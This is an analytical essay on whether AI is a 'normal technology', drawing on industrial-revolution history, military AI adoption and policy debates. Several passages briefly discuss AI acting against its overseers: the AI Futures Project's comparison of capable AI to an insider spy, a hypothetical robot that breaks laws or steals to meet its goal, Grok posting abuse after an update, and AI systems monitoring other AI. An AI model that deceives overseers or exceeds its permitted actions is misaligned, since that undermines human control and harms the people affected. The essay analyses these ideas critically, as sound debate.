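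Narayanan and Kapoor cite Ding for the claim that countries differ greatly in how well they spread innovations, with large effects on their power and growth. They use this claim to argue that governments should remove obstacles to adopting AI, through training, open data and better electricity grids. This is a reasonable use of the theory. But if diffusion determines which countries become powerful, then AI can also upset the balance of power while remaining a normal technology, an implication they don't discuss.

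Ding and Dafoe argue in a 2021 paper that a general-purpose technology affects military power over decades and in many small ways, partly by making the whole economy more productive. Electricity gave navies searchlights, wireless and central directors, which aimed and fired a ship's guns. About half of Britain's battle fleet had directors by 1914. Ding and Dafoe also argue that such technologies favour countries with a strong civilian industry behind them. Russia was the first to jam enemy radio in combat, in 1904, but it produced too little electricity to take full advantage of its invention. Its electricity output per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

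Drezner had predicted the opposite in 2019, arguing that private companies would spread general-purpose technologies quickly from leading countries to lagging ones and so narrow the gap between them. Ding and Dafoe reply that a country can own a dynamo without being able to electrify its army. China's war with Japan in 1894–95 supports them by showing that buying advanced weapons was not enough. China had bought two German-built battleships that were larger than anything in the Japanese fleet, and still lost. Shortages of good ammunition, poor coordination and corruption all contributed, so the defeat had as much to do with institutions as with industry.

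### Slow at home, sudden abroad

In past wars, a technology could spread slowly through the leading country and still bring sudden defeat to a country that lagged behind. This is a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly and think this gives people time to respond.

If one economy's productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than another's, the difference will be hard to notice in any one year, but after seventy years the ratio between them will have about doubled. The two countries can ignore this gap until they fight. War also has thresholds that economic growth does not, such as whether a fleet can get up the Yangtze. In 1842 a handful of steamers made that possible for the British, at a time when Britain's output per worker was growing by roughly 1% a year.

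The change took about two years for China, but Britain had needed seventy years or more to become able to send those ships. A technology can therefore spread slowly and still lead to a sudden defeat, and Ding's theory helps to explain why. Drezner objects that if the theory is right, countries start shifts in power decades before anyone sees the result, and few politicians plan that far ahead. He means this as a problem for policymakers, but it also fairly describes what happened to the Qing.

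Slow diffusion gave lagging countries some time to adapt. Japan's rulers saw American steam warships in Tokyo Bay in 1853, and within about forty years Japan had built an army and navy that defeated China, and ten years later Russia. China had longer, but lost to foreign powers again in 1860 and 1895. The argument that slow change allows institutions to adapt is therefore sound but incomplete, because a lagging country's rivals decide when to attack and so how long it has.

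### What the April 2025 essay leaves out

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor define arms races as competitions in which companies, governments or armies deploy ever more powerful AI with too little control. The danger is that careless competitors drive out careful ones. They regard this as an old problem with known remedies when the competitors are companies. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers cut corners on safety until regulators penalised them for it. They see no clear reason for countries to race, because accidents from badly supervised AI would mostly harm the country that allowed them.

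To support this, they compare AI to nuclear power, which they think is a better comparison for accidents in civilian use than the common one to nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons but not the power stations, whose risks fell on the people living nearby.

The comparison works only because the essay explicitly excludes military AI, though it agrees that military AI is a cause for concern. That limit is defensible for one essay about accidents, but it means the reassurance about races between countries applies to hospitals, cars and offices, and not to the kind of competition in which industrialisation did some of its worst damage. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by the commentator dkalish, noted the same gap in May 2025 and suggested that a framework based on how technology spreads within a country may overlook aspects of rivalry between states.

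Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project thank Narayanan and Kapoor for admitting that they exclude the military, but reply that the military is central to arms races, so an argument that leaves it out cannot dismiss them. They add that civilian and military AI are hard to separate, because the most advanced American systems come from OpenAI and Google rather than from arms manufacturers such as Lockheed Martin. A government that wants the best AI for its army therefore has a reason not to restrain the civilian companies that supply it. Alexander and his colleagues suspect that when opponents of regulation say America must compete with China, much of what they mean is military competition.

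The reply is convincing about the gap. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons also shared reactors, fuel and expertise, and governments often ran the two programmes together. But the reply doesn't show that a race between armies will end in catastrophe, or that governments will abandon safety rules for civilian AI to win one. To show either, Alexander and colleagues would need evidence about how governments and armies behave.

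### How armed forces are adopting AI

Some of that evidence has since come from Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the American military academy at West Point, who takes up the excluded subject in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026). He accepts that AI may be normal in business but argues that the forces that slow civilian adoption are weak or even reversed in the military. A hospital that adopts a bad system faces lawsuits, while an army that does so leaves taxpayers to pay for it or civilians on the battlefield to suffer the harm, and can often keep the failure secret. Commanders also fear that the enemy will adopt the technology first.

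The Pentagon's AI strategy fits this description. It calls adoption a race and tells officials to treat delay as a greater danger than imperfectly aligned AI. Under the strategy, exercises that make no serious use of AI may lose funding. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and their co-authors had placed such contracts in late 2026. By May 2026, according to Fudan University's summary of press reports, the Pentagon had cleared eight companies to deploy AI on classified networks. This arrangement also makes it harder for any one company to insist on its own limits.

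The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supports the point about civilian suppliers. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk because Anthropic had restricted how the military could use its models. Sullivan notes that less than a day later, American forces reportedly used Claude when they began their operations in Iran.

Some armies are already using AI to choose targets. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* reports that American military leaders credit Project Maven, which analyses drone and satellite images, with greatly reducing the time it takes to find and strike a target. Sullivan writes that AI tools let the Israeli military go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. Nobody outside the military knows how accurate those targets were. Sullivan also points out that the laws of war judge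 civilian deaths strike by strike, so more targets can mean many more deaths even if every strike is lawful.

Not everyone agrees that this is an arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) concluded that AI did not meet a standard definition, in which rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast. The defence analyst Paul Scharre made a similar point more recently in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He put AI at roughly 1% of the American defence budget and described an "adoption competition" over which military can learn to use the technology. The figure is low partly because private investors have already paid most of the cost of developing the models, and the Pentagon buys access to them. But Scharre's description fits Ding's theory well, and learning to use a technology usually takes longer than buying it.

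By that standard, AI diffusion in armed forces is still at an early stage. The Pentagon has given millions of personnel access to advanced AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't count civilian access as diffusion, and Ding and Dafoe wouldn't count military access either. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that even artificial general intelligence would have military effects only through hardware or infrastructure, such as fighter jets and pipelines, and armies replace their hardware slowly. Sullivan shows that militaries want to move faster than businesses and have fewer reasons to be careful, but not that AI has yet changed which countries win wars.

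It would be hard to know if AI were about to change the balance of power. The first steamship to visit the Pearl River arrived in 1830, ten years before the *Nemesis*, and anyone on the bank could see it moving against the wind. Arms control later depended on similarly visible things, such as weapons tests and numbers of missiles. Today a government can count a rival's ships and aircraft, but it can't easily tell how good their software is. Secrecy makes a country more likely to discover only in war that it has fallen behind.

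## Was the industrial revolution a normal event or an exceptional one?

Industrialisation was slow according to Britain's statistics but sudden for the countries Britain overtook, so writers on AI can draw very different lessons from it. Some treat it as an example of how technology ordinarily changes the world, while others see it as one of the largest changes in human history and ask whether AI could bring another.

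### A precedent and a yardstick

ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, a 2025 commentary from a technology think tank in Washington, treats the technological change of the last two centuries as normal. It lists about half a dozen general-purpose technologies, including electricity, fossil fuels, motorised transport and computing, and argues that each brought problems but profoundly improved people's lives. It doubts that AI will match even electricity. It also assumes that the major technologies of this period caused no widespread job losses or social instability, although power looms put hand-loom weavers out of work and industrialised foreign powers helped destabilise Qing China.

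Makrehchi (2025) draws a more careful comparison in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, likening AI to nuclear technology in its risks and to the industrial revolution in its effects on work. Makrehchi argues that past disruptive changes eventually became governable as people developed new norms and institutions. That process can take decades. Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill in 1771, and Parliament did not send professional inspectors into the mills until 1833.

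In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky used the industrial revolution as a benchmark for exceptional change. He defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the one that followed the invention of farming or the rise of industry. Karnofsky helped to run Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was about to make the risks of AI a priority.

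Since that leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. The first is being able to do all the work of human scientists in developing whatever technology drives such a transition. The second is being able to do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, or more than half of its wages, for about what it costs to employ people. The third is being a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main cause of the transition.

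Karnofsky defined transformative AI by the size of its effect, so AI does not have to be conscious, superintelligent or beyond anyone's control to qualify. It could therefore be transformative in his sense and normal in Narayanan and Kapoor's, if people kept control of it while using it to remake the economy over several decades. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to part of his detailed definition, because it includes what AI is able to do, while they count only what people use it for.

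Karnofsky also argued from history that it would be a mistake to dismiss a third such transition as unprecedented or impossible, since two have happened in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300. That is fair, but it doesn't make a third one likely soon. Two events in 10,000 years works out to about a 0.4% chance in any 20-year period. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, relying mainly on long conversations with AI researchers. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later helped found Anthropic.

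In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Luke Muehlhauser writes that most people who came across the definition of the term thought it meant something smaller. They had often heard of a coming "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase people use for much more modest changes. To show the scale he had in mind, he charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, including life expectancy, income and the capacity to make war. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than any that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. It was also larger than the changes that followed the second and third industrial revolutions, but that comparison is doubtful because it depends on attributing all the later gains to the first. Most of the rise in life expectancy and income came after 1870, when people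 had electricity and, later, antibiotics.

"Transformative" has caused much the same confusion as "normal". Muehlhauser conceded in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* that most people use it for much smaller changes than he does. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, call electricity transformative. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that it is far from obvious what would count as comparable to the industrial revolution, and proposes several levels of change. It calls change on the scale of farming or industry "radically transformative" and places change on the scale of electricity below it.

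### The case for a break

For most of history, better techniques mainly increased the population. When a village learned to grow more food, more of its children survived, and after a few generations each person had about as much to eat as before. Angus Maddison estimated that world output per person, in 1990 dollars, was about $470 in the year 1, $670 in 1820 and $7,600 in 2008. The early figures are informed guesses, but no plausible correction would close the gap between them and the 2008 figure. Industrial countries were the first in which population and income per person both kept growing for many generations.

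In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted a curve to estimates of total output over two million years. He found that three steady rates of growth, each much faster than the one before, described the estimates well.

| Growth mode | Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% |
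| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% |

The world economy has never sustained the industrial growth rate in the table. In Hanson's model, the economy is still approaching that rate. It has recently grown at around 3% a year, which doubles output in roughly 23 years.

Farming economies grew about 250 times as fast as hunting economies, and industrial economies have grown about 140 times as fast as farming ones. If another jump raised the growth rate by a similar factor, the world economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson thought the data suggested this only weakly. Two jumps are a tiny sample, and the oldest figures are largely population estimates because nobody can measure what hunters produced.

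AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* contrasts Hanson's growth modes with the idea that growth has been accelerating along a single curve. On Hanson's account, growth should stay near its current rate until a new mode begins, and might then become much faster. On the single-curve account, the industrial revolution was only when a long-running acceleration became easy to see.

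The single curve makes the industrial revolution look normal but the future look very strange, so continuity with the past is not always reassuring. David Roodman fitted one for Open Philanthropy in 2020, and his median date for infinite output was 2047. Since output can't really become infinite, he took this as a sign that the economy is unstable. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to a curve that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has been slowing since the 1960s, and world population is now far below their curve.

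### Growth before 1760

Economic historians who doubt that there was a sharp break describe a less dramatic kind of continuity. They rely partly on Crafts and Harley's low estimates of economic growth, and in the early 1980s Rondo Cameron called the term "industrial revolution" a misnomer.

England's economy had also been growing long before 1760. Broadberry and his colleagues estimate that income per head roughly doubled between the late thirteenth century and 1700. Most of the increase came after the Black Death and in the later seventeenth century, when population was falling or flat, but people kept the gains afterwards. Researchers at Cambridge found that 64% of men worked in farming in 1600 and 42% by 1740, a generation before Arkwright's mill. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson date the start of lasting productivity growth to about 1600.

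In *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1992), Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argued against the gradualists that national averages hide radical changes in particular regions, in how people organised work, and in the labour of women and children. The gradualists also have to explain why this growth lasted when earlier growth had always faded. Seventeenth-century Holland was rich and inventive but then largely stopped growing, and England in 1750 might well have done the same.

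The evidence suggests that the industrial revolution began slowly but was still exceptional, because its outcome had no precedent. The slow start counts against the view that a single invention caused it, and so against the idea that AI could repeat it without much else changing first.

### A singularity in the past

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the industrial revolution was exceptional enough to count as "the Singularity", a term that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized for the moment when machines more intelligent than people would end the human era. Shalizi argued in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a short blog post he introduced as a "semi-crank pet notion", that the Singularity had already happened and was over by the end of 1918.

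Shalizi argued that the industrial revolution had the features people expect of a Singularity. Technology grew exponentially, in ways that even geniuses could not predict. Human life changed massively and confusingly, and railways and telegraphs removed old limits of distance. Shalizi counted markets and bureaucracies as the vast, inhuman systems that process information and keep expanding. They operate without regard for people, including the people who make them up.

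The list is clever, but it leaves out the cause Vinge had in mind, the creation of something more intelligent than a person. Nobody had done that by 1918, and Shalizi acknowledged that markets and bureaucracies are not intelligent in the way people are. He shows that the industrial revolution had many of the effects people expect from superhuman AI. This is evidence that those effects don't require superhuman AI, but it leaves open what superhuman AI would do.

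The political scientist Henry Farrell applied this idea to the present dispute in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, which began as a lecture in Naples in 2025. He dropped the claim that the transformation was over by 1918, and thinks we are still in a "Slow Singularity" whose successive stages are mechanisation, electrification, computing and AI. In his view, neither "normal" nor "abnormal" describes it well. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute slow adoption largely to the difficulty of changing habits and organisations. Farrell adds that people fight over which changes should happen and who should benefit.

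Farrell and Shalizi developed the idea together in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call the whole process the Long Industrial Revolution. In their account, markets, bureaucracies and AI models all work by simplification. A price condenses a great deal of information about production and demand into one number, a census reduces a population to a table, and a language model reduces an enormous body of writing to statistical patterns that people can use. These simplifications let people coordinate on a scale that no individual could manage, but they can also do harm because of what they leave out.

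This makes it harder to rely on what Narayanan and Kapoor call "control." A bureaucracy is made up of people, and a minister can in principle overrule any clerk, yet the bureaucracy can do things that none of them wanted. If AI works like that, people could remain in charge of every system and still have little control over the result.

### One technology or many?

The dates chosen for the industrial revolution affect how unusual it looks. Shalizi dated its end to 1918, and Farrell thinks it is still going on. The economic historian Brad DeLong divides the change into one stage from 1750 to 1870, which opened up the possibilities, and another from 1870 to 2010, which set the patterns of modern life.

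Writers also often treat the industrial revolution as a single invention. In the AI Futures Project rebuttal, Alexander and colleagues call industrialisation and electrification "two technologies". Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay similarly uses the industrial revolution as its main example from "the history of transformative technologies". Electricity is arguably one technology, but the industrial revolution was a combination of many technologies and institutions.

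Even if steam, spinning machines and railways were each normal, the industrial revolution may not have been, depending on what "normal" means. A machine made entirely of steel parts is a steel machine, but a machine made entirely of light parts can still be heavy. If "normal" means that people control a technology, the parts can be normal when the whole is not, since nobody could have stopped industrialisation even though each mill owner could stop his own looms.

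If "normal" means common, a new general-purpose technology is fairly normal, at least in recent centuries, but an industrial revolution is not. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar count 24 general-purpose technologies since people first domesticated plants. Their list includes institutions as well as machines, such as the factory system and mass production. Karnofsky counts only two transitions of the largest size over roughly the same period.

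Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples nearly commit them to calling the industrial revolution normal. Their discussion of electricity includes the decades in which factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. They therefore apply "normal" to a technology together with the institutions that people built around it, and for electricity, that combination was much of the second industrial revolution. AI is broader still, since they use the term for a whole family of technologies.

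They therefore have to accept that normal technologies can add up to an industrial revolution, but they could call that revolution extraordinary without weakening their argument.

### Muscle and mind

Some critics, including the Effective Altruism Forum writer who questioned the name "normal", think even the industrial revolution is too mild a comparison for AI, because its machines replaced physical labor but not thinking.

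The blogger Kevin Drum made this argument in *Please God, no more about the Luddites*, in reply to the investor Steven Rattner, who had written that history was reassuring about jobs. Drum pointed out that there has been "precisely one (1) genuine Industrial Revolution". He agreed that it turned out fine, but saw no reason to expect the next one to do the same. He argued that a true AI could, by definition, do anything a brain can, so it would also do any new jobs it created, better and more cheaply.

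Horses show what can happen to workers who have only muscle to offer. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. People did better because they could move to work that engines couldn't do.

However, a sample of one is no more useful for predicting disaster than for predicting success, and Drum's conclusion follows from his definition of true AI. Anyone who doubts that such AI is coming soon, or that it will be cheap, has no reason to accept the rest of his argument. One of Drum's readers observed that millions of people in rich countries still do physical work two centuries after machines became stronger than humans, and asked why thinking should be any different. Part of the answer is that a plumber's job never required only strength, and office jobs may be similar. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan noted that radiologists have kept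 their work although nobody has identified a capability at which they outperform AI, and suggested that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks.

The line between muscle and mind is also less clear than Drum suggests. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations by hand, until machines took over that mental work. But those machines did only one of the many kinds of thinking that AI does. *AI is not normal technology* argues that every earlier technology complemented human thought, whereas AI imitates it, and that AI now proves theorems that people had spent years on. It also cites the hope that a human and a chess program together would always beat the program alone, which stopped being true around 2013.

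Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is a special case because speed matters so much in it. Elsewhere, they expect people to move into supervising AI, as factory workers moved into supervising machines. But supervising machines was mental work that the machines could not do, and supervising AI is also mental work. Some of the control methods Narayanan and Kapoor recommend already give part of it to AI, such as using language models to judge whether a proposed action is safe, or having simpler AI systems oversee more capable ones. People may well keep the job of deciding what they want, though it isn't clear that this would employ as many people as factories did.

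### Could AI act on its own?

The critics also think the comparison is too mild because steam engines had no goals of their own. *AI is not normal technology* calls AI the first technology able to act on the world with a mind of its own. Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project explain the danger by comparing computer security with espionage. A company can protect itself against ordinary hackers with good passwords and spam filters, because it knows the filter isn't plotting against it. An intelligence agency can't rely on such measures alone, because one of its own employees may be a foreign spy. They think highly capable AI would put everyone in the agency's position.

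Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this treats gaining capability and gaining power as a single step. They expect AI to become more and more capable, but argue that it could still have little power, because people decide what it may do. A system would have to prove reliable in less important decisions long before anyone let it make important ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and would never give it access to a power station.

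This describes careful organisations well, and the record of self-driving cars mostly supports it. Cruise, which took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Alexander and colleagues give Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, as a counterexample. After an untested update in July 2025, it called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company withdrew it only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The episode shows that a public failure doesn't always lead to a long shutdown, though the stakes are lower for a chatbot than for a power station.

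Farrell and Shalizi give a different answer to the claim that AI may act on its own. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), they and their co-authors argue that large models are primarily a means for people to use information that others have gathered, as writing and print were, rather than intelligent agents. That may be right about the models, but companies can still build agents out of them, and an agent that makes purchases or edits files can do damage whether or not it has a mind.

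The complaint that AI may replace thought or act on its own is a reason to deny that AI is normal technology. Critics who raise the objection from the industrial revolution accept that AI is normal but question how reassuring that is. A critic can use both as alternatives, arguing that the history is alarming if AI is normal and a poor guide if it isn't. The complaint depends on what AI systems can do and how much freedom people give them, which research on the industrial revolution can't settle. The objection depends on what happened when people used machines that they fully controlled. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that control and deployment will remain human choices, that answers only the complaint, because people also made all the choices in the cotton mills.

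## If AI is normal, what follows for policy on its dangers?

Cotton mill owners decided how to use their machines, and workers lived with the results until Parliament intervened. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of AI's dangers to come from people's choices too, so they want governments to influence those choices. The last part of "AI as Normal Technology" is about how governments should do this.

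### Resilience or nonproliferation?

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm, recover from it and adapt, wherever the harm comes from. They borrow the idea from the scholars Marchant and Stevens, who compare it with risk analysis, precaution and legal liability. Narayanan and Kapoor think risk analysis and precaution won't work for AI because nobody can identify its risks well enough before people use it. Liability works better, but victims often can't prove what caused the harm. Resilience means preparing so that an accident or attack does less damage.

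Many of the measures proposed in "AI as Normal Technology" would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. Governments would protect the free press, hire more technical staff and fund research into how criminals actually use AI. Developers of high-stakes systems would have to disclose more about them and report accidents, and whistleblowers would have legal protection. Software companies and other defenders would get incentives to use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems.

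Narayanan and Kapoor mostly favour defences outside the AI model. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password can ask a chatbot for a persuasive email, and the chatbot can't distinguish this from a request for a marketing email. If its developer trained it to refuse such requests, honest users would be refused too. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve email filters, browsers and staff training, which stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

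Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, which tries to prevent harm by limiting who can build or obtain a technology, for example by licensing powerful models or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that the knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread, that training keeps getting cheaper and that criminals can ignore a licensing law. They also think nonproliferation would be dangerous if it worked. If only a few companies built powerful AI, thousands of products would depend on the same models, and attackers could exploit one flaw in all of them, as they did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

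Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their advice could backfire if they are wrong about superintelligence. Open models and multiple regulators spread power widely, which helps against monopolists and would-be dictators but would make an uncontrollable AI harder to contain. They therefore recommend these steps cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. That safeguard is limited, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

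The programme is still too large to be called complacent. It also includes stronger social safety nets, compensation for people who lose out to automation, and public money for journalism and the arts, possibly raised by taxing AI companies. Narayanan did give critics some grounds for the charge in his World Bank slides, where he summed up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." He and Kapoor have since become less confident.

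### Is the programme large enough?

It is less clear that the programme would be enough for an upheaval on the scale of industrialisation. Narayanan and Kapoor aimed most of their detailed policy proposals at catastrophes, although they consider inequality and concentrated power more important if AI is normal. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they conceded that they should have been clearer about how resilience would help with more diffuse harms. They recommend compensating people who lose out, but don't say how much this would cost or how a government could win over the people who would have to pay.

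Paul Ohm, who reviewed their work for Jotwell, broadly agrees with them but makes a similar complaint. He thinks they rely too much on resilience, and wants them to say more about how AI strengthens those who are already too powerful. In *AI Snake Oil*, they refused to leave AI's future to "the people currently in charge". He finds less of that spirit in their later essays, which recommend milder steps such as research funding and early warning systems.

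In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali proposes a stronger programme while still calling AI "normal". Ali, who works on policy at Vanderbilt University, is worried about Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which control roughly two-thirds of the market for the computing power that AI companies rent. Ali would apply the rules that governments have long used for utilities. The three companies would have to treat all customers alike and make their systems work with those of competitors, and regulators could break the companies up if necessary. The precedent is the American railroads, which carried 90% of the country's coal when states and Congress regulated their prices.

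That precedent is encouraging about the tools of regulation but not about how quickly governments adopt them. The first American railroads opened around 1830. Congress created a federal railroad regulator in 1887 and did not let it set maximum rates until 1906.

### How long did Britain take?

Britain was about as slow to deal with the harms of its own industrial revolution. In 1784, doctors investigated a fever at a cotton mill near Manchester. They thought long hours had made it worse and advised shorter ones for children. Robert Peel, a co-owner of the mill and father of the future prime minister, eventually took a bill through Parliament. The Act of 1802 limited the working day to twelve hours for apprentices, mostly pauper children whom parishes had sent to the mills. It relied on unpaid local visitors for enforcement, and many owners ignored it.

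In 1819 Parliament barred children under nine from cotton mills, again without appointing inspectors. In 1833 it appointed four inspectors for about 3,000 textile mills. They had trouble checking children's ages because England did not begin registering births nationally until 1837.

Parliament took just as long to improve sanitation in the towns. Cholera first reached Britain in 1831. The Public Health Act of 1848, passed as a second epidemic approached, let towns set up health boards but required one only where more than 23 people in every thousand died each year. Many ratepayers objected to the cost of sewers, and Parliament let the national board that supervised the work lapse in 1858. The Public Health Act of 1875, passed about forty years after the high urban death rates of the 1830s, required local authorities everywhere to provide drainage and clean water.

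Workers who tried to protect themselves through trade unions also had to wait for the law to change. Parliament outlawed unions in 1799, lifted the ban in 1824 and restricted their activities again the next year. It gave unions secure legal status in 1871 and allowed peaceful picketing in 1875.

| Problem | Starting point | First law to address it | First law with real force | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
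| Children's work in mills | 1784 (doctors' report) | 1802 | 1833 | 49 years |
| Disease in towns | 1831 (first cholera epidemic) | 1848 | 1875 | 44 years |
| Ban on unions | 1799 (the ban itself) | 1824 | 1871 | 72 years |

The starting points are debatable, but counting from the first law instead still gives lags of 31, 27 and 47 years, a generation or more. The hand-loom weavers never got a law. Parliament rejected a minimum wage for them in 1808, and a royal commission concluded in 1841 that legislation could do little to help them.

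This history partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Britain's institutions did adapt, without a revolution, and other countries learned from its experience. Prussia barred young children from factories in 1839, when it had far fewer factories than Britain. Governments today also start with more regulators. Parliament had no factory inspectors in 1802, but the regulators who oversee medical devices already cover companies that sell AI systems for diagnosing patients.

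The same history gives much less reason to trust institutions to use their time well. Parliament could act quickly to protect employers. It passed the ban on unions in about a month, and in 1812 it made breaking stocking frames a capital crime, about a year after the Luddites' first attacks. But it was slow to protect mill children, whose parents mostly couldn't vote. Even after the reform of 1832, only about one man in five could. Many working men in the towns gained the vote in 1867, and the laws that secured the unions and made sewers compulsory followed within eight years.

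The delay therefore had at least as much to do with who held power as with how fast the machines spread. If spinning machines had spread at half the speed, Parliament would have had more time to act, but it might also have waited longer. This seriously weakens the argument that slow diffusion gives institutions time to respond. It also strengthens Ohm's complaint, because AI could weaken the political pressure that made governments act in the past if it concentrates power.

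Institutions still respond to harms at very different speeds. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, partly because of automated trading. Regulators approved automatic trading halts about five weeks later. The harm was obvious, the people who lost money had influence, and a regulator was already in place. All three conditions are weaker for social media, where Narayanan and Kapoor admit that regulators have been slow, partly because researchers still dispute what harm it does. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport, where people can usually trace an accident to its cause, and others to resemble social media. Lower wages and concentrated power look more like the harms of social media than like transport accidents.

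### Can safety law come too early?

Ohm draws the opposite lesson from the industrial revolution. He argues that ambitious laws against the catastrophic harms of future AI, such as the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would come too early and aim at the wrong targets. He exempts laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs, from this criticism.

Ohm's reading depends partly on a change he made in quoting Narayanan and Kapoor's analogy with the dawn of industrialisation. They wrote that people will be better able to prepare for what comes next if "the scenario we describe in Part II" materialises. In that scenario, AI is far more advanced than it is today but still under human control. Ohm replaced that phrase with bracketed words about AI models achieving "superintelligence". In his version, Narayanan and Kapoor seem to advise governments to wait for superintelligence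 before preparing for it, whereas in the original, governments would be preparing from a much safer position.

The Act of 1802 gives Ohm some support, because Parliament did target the wrong group. It wrote the law for apprentices, whom remote water-powered mills relied on heavily. Steam then let owners build in towns and hire children who lived with their parents, and the Act's limit on hours didn't cover them. But this mistake did little damage, far less than the thirty years without inspectors did. Owners lost hardly anything, and Parliament had established that it could regulate hours inside a private mill.

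Parliament learned what to regulate partly from factory inspectors. In 1844, after a decade of their reports, it required owners to fence off dangerous machinery. This favours early laws that collect information, such as the transparency and accident-reporting rules that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. A detailed early law could still do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such laws can freeze business models and product categories. A misdirected AI law could do much more damage than the Act of 1802 did.

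### Thompson's objection

Thompson accepted the normal technology thesis for jobs but not for AI's dangers. Cars changed the world, he said, "but they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". According to Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he argued that AI is abnormal because its abilities are emergent, meaning that they appear unplanned and may surprise even the developers. He pointed to cyberattacks and biological weapons and feared that AI would soon become dangerous in many other fields. He thought this justified "extraordinary" regulations to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

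Thompson did not define "extraordinary", so Kapoor and Narayanan proposed three criteria. An intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that haven't yet occurred, if it burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. They say that each criterion an intervention meets raises the standard of justification, not that governments should never intervene in these ways.

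Precaution is a mark of much familiar regulation. Regulators keep a new medicine off the market until its maker shows that it is safe, and few people find this extraordinary. But legislatures set up these systems openly, and companies know the rules in advance. Bypassing ordinary lawmaking is therefore the most useful of the three marks for distinguishing extraordinary measures from ordinary ones.

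Kapoor and Narayanan use nuclear weapons to show what an extraordinary policy requires. Limiting their spread has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. These limits have been at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that rival states can match the best models within months. Nuclear policy also dealt with one technology, while governments that restrict AI would face the same task again whenever another powerful digital technology appeared.

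They also cite encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, asked for a way to read private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Courts and later administrations reversed most of these measures, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The episode is a good example of a government misjudging a technology, but encryption mainly protects people, while a model that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders.

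Dynamite is their example of a technology that led people to accept more government power, since terrorists' use of it helped bring about FBI surveillance. Britain also restricted the explosive itself. In 1869, two years after Alfred Nobel patented dynamite, Parliament began requiring a licence to make, sell or carry explosives containing nitroglycerine. Licensing a dangerous technology was therefore an ordinary part of industrialisation, at least after fatal accidents and where inspectors could find the factories. Kapoor and Narayanan can reply that licensing would be harder to enforce for AI, because models are much harder to find than explosives factories, but that difficulty doesn't make licensing an extraordinary policy.

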